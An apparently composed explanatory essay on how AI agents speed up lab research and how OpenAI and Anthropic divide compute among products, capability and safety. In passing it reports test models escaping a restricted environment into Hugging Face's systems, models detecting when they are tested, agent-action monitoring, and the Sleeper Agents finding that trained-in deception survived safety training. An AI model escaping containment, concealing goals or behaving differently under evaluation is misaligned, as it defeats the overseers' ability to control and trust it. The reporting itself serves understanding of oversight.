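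Careful researchers can make up for limited compute if small experiments reliably predict what will happen in a large model, but not if each promising idea needs a test near full size. Which of these holds was still an open question in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI that improves AI, noted that compute for experiments might be a strong complement to research labour and left this bottleneck out of its model.

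### AI agents as research labour

Until about 2024, a lab could increase L only by hiring. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, now lets it buy some research labour with compute. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as

L = H + (A × K_inf)/c

where H is human labour, K_inf is the compute for running models, A is the quality of the algorithms and c is the compute needed to run one AI worker. The formula treats an AI worker as a perfect substitute for a human one, which today's agents are not. It does explain why they matter to a lab with plenty of money. The lab can add to its workforce as soon as chips are available, and each improvement in its algorithms lets the same chips do more work. The limits in the table above apply in reverse, though. If agents multiplied research labour by ten while compute for experiments stayed the same, effort would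 rise between 1.8 and 4.3 times, depending on σ.

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on how much its researchers use agents. It counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent-workday. In June 2026 agents in its research organisation still worked fewer hours than people, but by early September they were logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agent-workdays later reached 5.7 a day per researcher, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

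An agent-workday measures how long an agent runs, which is a poor guide to how much it achieves. An agent may spend eight hours on work that a researcher then throws away, or finish in minutes something that would take a person a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 therefore adds estimates of how often agents succeed without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may reflect which tasks people chose to hand over. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

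Agents have contributed less to choosing what to research. OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, some who work on the first and largest stage of training said they had developed solutions with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had suggested important ideas. People also need to check agents' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that it can look finished but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

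In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days a year, the median comes to $600,000, comparable to a good salary, though the computing probably cost OpenAI much less.

OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would sacrifice to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those losses are equally bad and the elasticity is 1, the weight on compute in the production function is about 0.59, fairly close to the equal weights in the worked case. This check is crude because it relies on opinions about a hypothetical trade and ignores the labour that agents supply.

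Anthropic measures code instead of hours. Its prospectus reports that Claude wrote 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution or give the amount of code that went into use without human changes. The numbers come from Anthropic's own systems and serve as advertising for Claude Code.

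Even an accurate count of code would exaggerate the effect on research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If an agent made the coding instantaneous, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects. One reader of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described a similar limit, testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. A 45-fold rise in code therefore probably means that engineers now write a lot of code that wasn't worth the effort before. Revenue per employee, which rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year according to Mint, is an even worse measure of research because it depends on how many customers buy Claude and at what price.

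Anthropic nevertheless expects agents to give it a lasting advantage. According to Rai, it told investors that the benefits of using compute internally compound because each version of Claude helps to build the next. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that this loop is the core of the business plan, since the company also warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve the loop. A lab that believes this has a reason to give its own researchers compute even when paying customers want it.

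### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR, a donation-funded non-profit in Berkeley, made the most thorough outside attempt to find out whether all this activity speeds up progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying unpublished data on models, compute, headcount and AI use and holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

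The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other companies do.

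METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7 times because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025. Researchers told METR that Claude helped mostly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

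Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on average, they estimated the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR had particular reason to be cautious because, in a randomised trial described in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), experienced programmers believed that AI tools were making them faster when their tasks took 19% longer. The trial shows that people can misjudge their own speed, but it is little guide to what agents can do now, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker.

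OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. On OpenAI's internal version of the same index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, but the overlap between the two periods hides some of any speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, had already warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use.

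METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. If researchers and large experiments were perfect complements, the extra labour from AI agents should have added little on its own. METR's findings are some evidence against this, but they don't rule it out, because Anthropic was also buying much more compute during the same period.

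Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR took no payment, but it depends on labs for access, and one team member held talks with Anthropic about a role and declined a job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

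The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety research, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

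## How compute is divided between customers, capability research and safety

A lab can use the same chip to answer a customer's question, train a stronger model or test a model for dangerous behaviour. When chips are scarce, the lab has to decide which of these uses gets fewer than it needs.

### Who decides

Top executives at OpenAI have the final say on how compute is divided. The company sets compute budgets for its research teams every quarter, and a team that needs more between budget meetings can request extra capacity, known internally as "flex" compute. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports that Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped decide these requests, and that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals. In early 2026 researchers were still applying to top executives for computing "credits". Tom's Hardware notes that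 Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of chips.

Executives can estimate the value of the compute that serves customers from what those customers pay. Capability research is harder to value, but it leads to models the lab can sell. Safety research has a weaker financial case. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors in a draft of its prospectus that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. A lab that divided its chips purely by expected revenue would probably give safety just enough to satisfy customers and regulators. To give it more, leaders would have to give up some revenue or progress.

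### The split at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and most of the increase went to uses other than serving customers. The figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the prospectus, and percentages of the total are in brackets.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
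|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) | 4.9 times |

Only the first two rows come from Anthropic's accounts. The serving figure is a maximum, probably because its accounting category can include costs other than compute. Tom's Hardware estimated the most that free access could have cost, then subtracted that and the serving figure from the total. The last row is the remainder, so it is a minimum for everything else, including the staff's everyday use of Claude.

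Serving took a smaller share even though Anthropic was rationing Claude in the spring of 2026 and paying customers faced outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic could presumably have served more people by taking chips from its researchers, but it evidently chose not to take enough to end the shortage.

OpenAI's compute was divided in a similar way in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on serving, which puts research and training at about 74% of the total. The research cost is the least certain part of the estimate. OpenAI's documents gave it as $1 billion, but the company was spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the figure. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, research and training would be 80% of the total, and if it had counted the whole cost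 at once, 69%. The serving figure leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, which is right for judging how OpenAI divided its chips, because OpenAI could not allocate Microsoft's.

The two companies have since moved in opposite directions. By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI. ChatGPT's popularity probably explains much of this, because OpenAI has to serve around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing. The comparison between the companies is rough, because one set of figures comes from a prospectus and the other from press reports, and the companies may classify the same work differently.

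### How much goes to safety

These figures do not show either company's safety share, because safety and capability research both count as research and development. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research. thezvi, who read the public version closely, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to look like a normal company.

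Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety. The share was about 12% for research carried out by AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. If the 6% figure includes AI-run research, as it seems to, safety received less than 6% of the compute used for the rest of the company's research.

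As a very rough guide to the money involved, 6% of the $5.93 billion in the table is about $360 million for half a year, or 4% of Anthropic's whole compute bill. The true amount could be quite different, because a single week may not be typical and Anthropic's definition of research compute may not match the last row of the table.

Anthropic calls its percentages conservative because it counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Because the two kinds of research overlap, a lab could report a much higher safety share by classifying the same experiments differently. Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses very little compute.

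Outsiders have not checked the 6% figure, and Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that would have covered it. The company wrote that it would expect its measurements to change if labs coordinated a slowdown. The remark covered all its published measurements, not specifically the safety share, but it suggests that competition affects how Anthropic uses its resources.

### What OpenAI did when demand surged

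A quarterly budget works only while demand stays close to the forecast. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people began turning photographs into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. At one point ChatGPT gained more than a million users in under an hour. Making an image takes a lot of computing, and Altman wrote that OpenAI's GPUs were "melting". The company delayed the feature for free users and temporarily limited its use.

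Those limits were not enough. In May of that year, Altman said OpenAI had also borrowed computing capacity from research and slowed down some features, according to Okemwa's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. Brockman later called the transfer a "very painful" decision that amounted to "sacrificing the future for the present", in a video that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* discusses.

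Brockman was arguing in the video that OpenAI needed far more compute, so he had a reason to make the shortage sound dramatic. Gizmodo suspected him of making excuses for OpenAI falling behind Google. But Altman had said much the same thing in May, months before Google released Gemini 3, so there is little reason to doubt that the transfer happened. In these remarks, neither man said how much compute was moved, how long the researchers went without it, or whether safety research lost any.

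Research gave way because the effects of delaying it appear later and are harder to see. If OpenAI had refused more image requests, users would have complained within minutes and some would have left. When a lab postpones an experiment, the effect appears months later, perhaps as a slightly weaker model, and people outside the lab may never know about it. Postponing safety research may leave a fault that nobody finds until after release. An executive under pressure can therefore take compute from research again and again, and each decision will look reasonable by itself.

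A lab with enough money can avoid some of these choices by buying more compute, if it can find a supplier. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and cited $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity as a main reason for its operating loss (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*). Shareholders bore part of the cost of this capacity, without which researchers or customers might have had less compute.

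### The researchers who left OpenAI

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times article republished in The Irish Times, describes a more lasting change than the short emergency of the image craze. Ten current and former employees said that by February 2026 OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models often had their requests for compute refused, or received too little to find out whether an idea worked. Teams working on the image and video generators DALL-E and Sora also felt neglected.

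Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had spent seven years at OpenAI, left in January. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. The company's leaders turned down his requests for more compute and staff, according to people close to him, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. This may have been an ordinary scientific judgment, and Pachocki may have been right. Even a lab under no pressure for quick results would have to refuse some ideas.

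Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the claim that the company was neglecting long-term work, saying that foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product. If he meant the majority of all OpenAI's compute, his statement is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that serving took about half of it in 2025. Nearly all research compute would have to go to foundational work, or OpenAI would have to have shifted a large share of its compute away from serving since then. If Chen meant the majority of research compute, he and the employees could all be right, because a company can do a lot of long-term research on language models while refusing chips to researchers working on other things.

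The account is better evidence that OpenAI concentrated on its main product than that it cut safety research. Of the three departures it describes, Andrea Vallone's is the most closely related to safety. She led research on how ChatGPT should behave and then joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. They did not say that she lacked compute. The third person to leave, the economist Tom Cunningham, had suggested that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

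### The promise of 20%

A lab could try to protect safety research by promising it a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI made such a promise on 5 July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

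OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to solving superintelligence alignment. It calls the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but says OpenAI expects many other teams to contribute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post described the mission in a headline as eating up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

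The promise was much smaller than that headline implied, because "secured to date" limited it to a share of the compute OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, however much it bought later. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI also never explained the schedule, which could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

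Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips show roughly how much these readings differ. Epoch put the total at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2023 and about 1.74 million two years later. The table uses the 2023 figure to approximate what OpenAI had secured by July of that year, when it probably had fewer chips running but may also have had contracts for more.

| Reading of the promise | Chips for alignment at the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of OpenAI's compute at that time |
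|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has | about 350,000 | 20% |
| A fifth of its 2023 compute, in every year | about 21,000 | 1.2% |
| A fifth of its 2023 compute, spread over four years | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the fourth year | about 1,000 to 2,000 | about 0.1% |

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the regular quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra ("flex") compute. The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one of the sources said that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

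Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left. He wrote in a series of posts that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes "struggling for compute", and that its research was getting harder to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

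Product demand may not have been the only cause. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team was always short of compute and Sutskever's absence made the shortage worse. In either case, the team's compute depended on its leaders' influence, and a fixed promise might have prevented that.

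On the narrowest reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team, because more than three of the four years remained. It did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it could have argued that most of the compute was due later or that other teams' work counted. However, it had stopped funding the group it described as its main bet on the problem, and several people, as well as Leike in a public statement, said the group had been short of chips. Those people were anonymous and mostly sympathetic to the team, though they agreed on the central point. The promise also had no schedule and no agreed way of measuring it, so the team had very little to appeal to when executives refused its requests.

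Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical methods for making future ones safe. A lab can defend this emphasis because researchers learn a lot from real systems. It also moves safety work closer to the next product, and the launch gives executives a commercial reason to fund that work.

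### The cost of monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI said that monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute that work uses, and that it would not pass the cost on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI had introduced the monitoring after models it was testing broke out of a restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. It announced the figure along with a pause in some of its training.

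The compute OpenAI reports using for monitoring is a fraction of whatever work the system covers, while the 20% it promised in 2023 was a fraction of a fixed stock of compute, so the monitoring figure does not show that OpenAI kept its promise. If the covered work would otherwise use 10 out of every 100 units of the lab's compute, monitoring adds 2 units, and if it would use 50, monitoring adds 10. Outsiders cannot convert the figure into a share of total compute without knowing how much work OpenAI considers risky enough to cover.

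Safety research and monitoring also use compute for different purposes. The Superalignment team was supposed to develop new methods, and could have used its whole compute budget without success. A monitor applies an existing method to a model that is already running. The compute it needs rises automatically as the lab does more of the monitored work, so executives cannot let it shrink through neglect, as they can with a research budget. But a lab could double the compute it uses for monitoring without learning anything about how to build a model that does not need monitoring.

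Anthropic also monitors its own agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and a system screened each action before it took place. That month the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, while a second system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. A lab that runs this many agents needs some control over them just to protect its own computers. Counting all such screening as safety work would raise safety's share of a lab's compute without any new safety research.

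### Whether the share or the amount matters

As a lab grows, the amount of compute it uses for safety can rise even as safety's share of the total falls. If a lab's total compute increases from 100 units to 1,000 and the share for safety drops from 10% to 4%, safety compute rises from 10 units to 40. The number of safety staff can also rise while their share of the workforce falls.

| | Before | After |
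|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safety share | 10% | 4% |
| Safety compute | 10 | 40 |
| Compute for everything else | 90 | 960 |
| Other compute for each unit of safety compute | 9 | 24 |

Safety research has four times as much compute as before, while everything else has almost eleven times as much. Safety compute rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than safety's share shrinks. Here the total grew tenfold, so safety researchers would have ended up with less compute than they started with only if their share had fallen below 1%.

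People who think the amount of compute matters most see safety as a set of scientific problems. A method for detecting deception takes a certain number of experiments to develop, and those experiments need the same amount of compute whatever the rest of the lab is doing. On this view, the lab's safety researchers are better off with 40 units at a large company than with 10 at a small one, so commercial success has helped them. OpenAI's 2023 promise makes most sense on this view, because OpenAI committed a fixed quantity of compute to solving the core of a problem in four years. Even then, the plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research and later run it on "vast amounts of compute".

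The opposing view is that safety problems grow as models become more capable. A stronger model may have abilities that older tests do not cover, and some of the other 960 units go towards producing such models sooner. Safety researchers then have to keep pace with a much larger effort, so their resources should be judged relative to it. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this in promising to match safety work to the stakes of each new model, although they do not commit OpenAI to any particular share.

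The choice between the two measures depends partly on how large the experiments need to be. Suppose a thorough test on the lab's largest model used 1 unit of compute before the expansion and uses 10 units afterwards, because the largest model now takes ten times as much compute to train and run. If the safety team's compute grew from 10 units to 40, the team could run 10 such tests before the expansion but only 4 after it. If a small model is good enough for the experiment, each test still uses 1 unit and the team can run 40.

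Better algorithms change how much compute a given piece of work needs. In an investor video that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained that a fourfold "compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100. Safety experiments of a fixed size could also need less compute. But Brown added that Anthropic can instead use the full 100 units to train a more intelligent model, and in that case a test on the newest model may need as much compute as before.

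Safety research that can be done on small models benefits from a lab's growth even when safety's share of compute falls, but the lab may run fewer safety tests on each new frontier model. The share of compute spent on safety is a better guide to a lab's priorities than the amount, because a successful lab can increase every budget without giving anything up.

Anthropic has almost certainly increased the amount of compute it uses for safety. Its compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, so if safety received 6% of it in 2026, the amount would have fallen only if safety's share a year earlier had been above about 30%. Anthropic has not published a share for 2025. The share could have doubled from 3% or halved from 12%, and safety would have more compute now in either case.

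## The argument that a safety-focused lab needs commercial success

Anthropic reports giving about 6% of its research compute to safety, and it spends far more on building models to sell. Its leaders defend this course with an argument that they have made in pieces, in essays, interviews and the company's prospectus. It has five premises:

1. Useful safety research needs the most capable models.
2. Building those models takes revenue and investment.
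3. A lab at the front of the field can influence its rivals and the law.
4. If that lab stood aside, less careful labs would lead.
5. The lab will keep its priorities while it competes.

If all five premises are true, a lab founded to make AI safe should try to succeed commercially. The need for research on frontier models and the hope of influencing other labs each support this conclusion separately. Someone who thinks small models are enough for safety research might still want a careful lab among the leading ones. But both reasons depend on the fifth premise, because a lab that loses its priorities while pursuing commercial success will not do the research or set an example.

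### Safety research and the money behind it

When Vox visited Anthropic in 2023, the researcher Evan Hubinger was planning a version of Claude that deceived people on purpose. It would have a public goal, such as being helpful, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback would remove the hidden goal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues reported that deceptive behaviour they had trained into models survived standard safety training. It survived best in the largest models, so a lab that studied only small ones might have concluded that the problem was easy to fix.

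Safety researchers could study frontier models without working for a company that builds and sells them, as METR does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs could also test one another's models and share compute for safety work. The reply is that outsiders see only what a model's owner lets them see. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that they have received less, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Some experiments also require retraining a model, which outsiders can rarely do with the newest ones.

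Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that safety research needs ever stronger models right now. Amodei compares safety research on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the first premise is no longer a reason to hurry.

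The second premise is easier to defend, since frontier models cost billions of dollars. Safe Superintelligence raised billions without selling anything, but far less than Anthropic has raised. But earning the money changes what a lab has to do. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A lab that funds safety research from sales therefore has to keep releasing new models. If safety gets 6% of its research compute, the lab also spends almost $16 on compute for other research for every $1 it spends on compute for safety. Anthropic could reply that some of the $16 supports safety research too, because it produces the models that safety researchers study. That is fair, but it leaves open how much revenue is enough.

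### Influence on rivals and the law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how a careful lab might lead its competitors to be more careful too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The lab publishes safety techniques that competitors can adopt. Its good practices also attract job candidates, so competitors copy those practices to avoid losing staff. When candidates accept a job because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

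Most of this comes only from Amodei, but competitors have also copied Anthropic in public. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and other leading companies followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators in September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

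Anthropic's influence on the law is harder to measure. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a plan to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Attorneys general from both parties also opposed the plan, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, so we can't tell how much the company's opposition mattered. Fame does get Anthropic attention from politicians. Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump responded on social media, though only to reject the idea and call the danger of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

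A leading lab also makes other labs go faster. thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can run its race to the top on safety, which pushes other labs to speed up in both races. If the standard at the top is still far too low, as thezvi believes, this trade-off is bad for the world. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that a lab can still influence others from behind, though less strongly, but he argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. They disagree about whether the extra influence from being first outweighs the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

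### Whether less careful labs would lead

Amodei argues that if Anthropic stopped building AI, the world would lose the benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first. Epoch AI estimates, according to Yeni Şafak, that models anyone can download, including Chinese ones, are only about four months behind the best closed models. This gives his argument some support, because a lab that stopped for half a year could expect others to catch up.

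But every lab can make the same argument. OpenAI made a similar one in its Charter, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to compete with it. If each worried group enters the race because the others are in it, together they create the race they feared. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi criticises Amodei on similar grounds, for asserting that others will go ahead regardless and then ruling out most of what might slow them down.

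Supporters of the argument reply that a prediction can be partly self-fulfilling and still be right, because Anthropic cannot make the other labs stop by stopping first. But the argument also assumes that those labs are less careful, which isn't always obvious. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns in September 2026, less than a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

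The fifth premise, that the lab keeps its priorities, is a factual claim that can be judged only by what the lab has done when safety conflicted with its commercial interests. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi asks how the company would find that out. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that models may detect when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

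### The Claude model that Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT. *Core views on AI safety* says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei has since said in interviews that the company was afraid of starting an arms race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

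The decision may have cost Anthropic the lead in consumer chatbots. By July 2023 OpenAI had raised over $11 billion and Anthropic $1.45 billion, according to Vox. Most of that gap probably has other causes, since OpenAI was five years older and had been working with Microsoft since 2019. Anthropic had also raised only about $700 million in its first two funding rounds, so if it had decided otherwise, it might have run out of chips even faster than OpenAI did. The sacrifice was real, but Anthropic's leaders could not have known in 2022 how large it would be, because even OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to do so well.

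By not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, Anthropic may have delayed the start of the race by at most about eight months. That time could have been useful for safety research, but there is no way to check whether a public Claude would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT.

Anthropic's defenders can see this as confirming the fourth premise, because a careful lab held back and another lab started the race anyway. Anthropic then had to catch up with less money and less influence. Someone who thinks Anthropic should have stayed out can cite the same events. OpenAI, which went first, also had a charter putting humanity's interests first, so the race did not begin with a company indifferent to safety. And when Anthropic released Claude, it gave OpenAI one more competitor.

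The episode is a weaker test of the third premise. Few people outside Anthropic knew about the unreleased model, so withholding it could not set an example for other labs or lead job candidates to ask them for similar restraint. Anthropic also had no customers and was little known at the time. The case suggests that a lab must publicize its restraint if it wants others to copy it.

### A model of the race

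*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013, analyzes this kind of competition mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

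A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. At e = 0, a rival's safe win is as good as the team's own, and at e = 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore prefers to lose as long as

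s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

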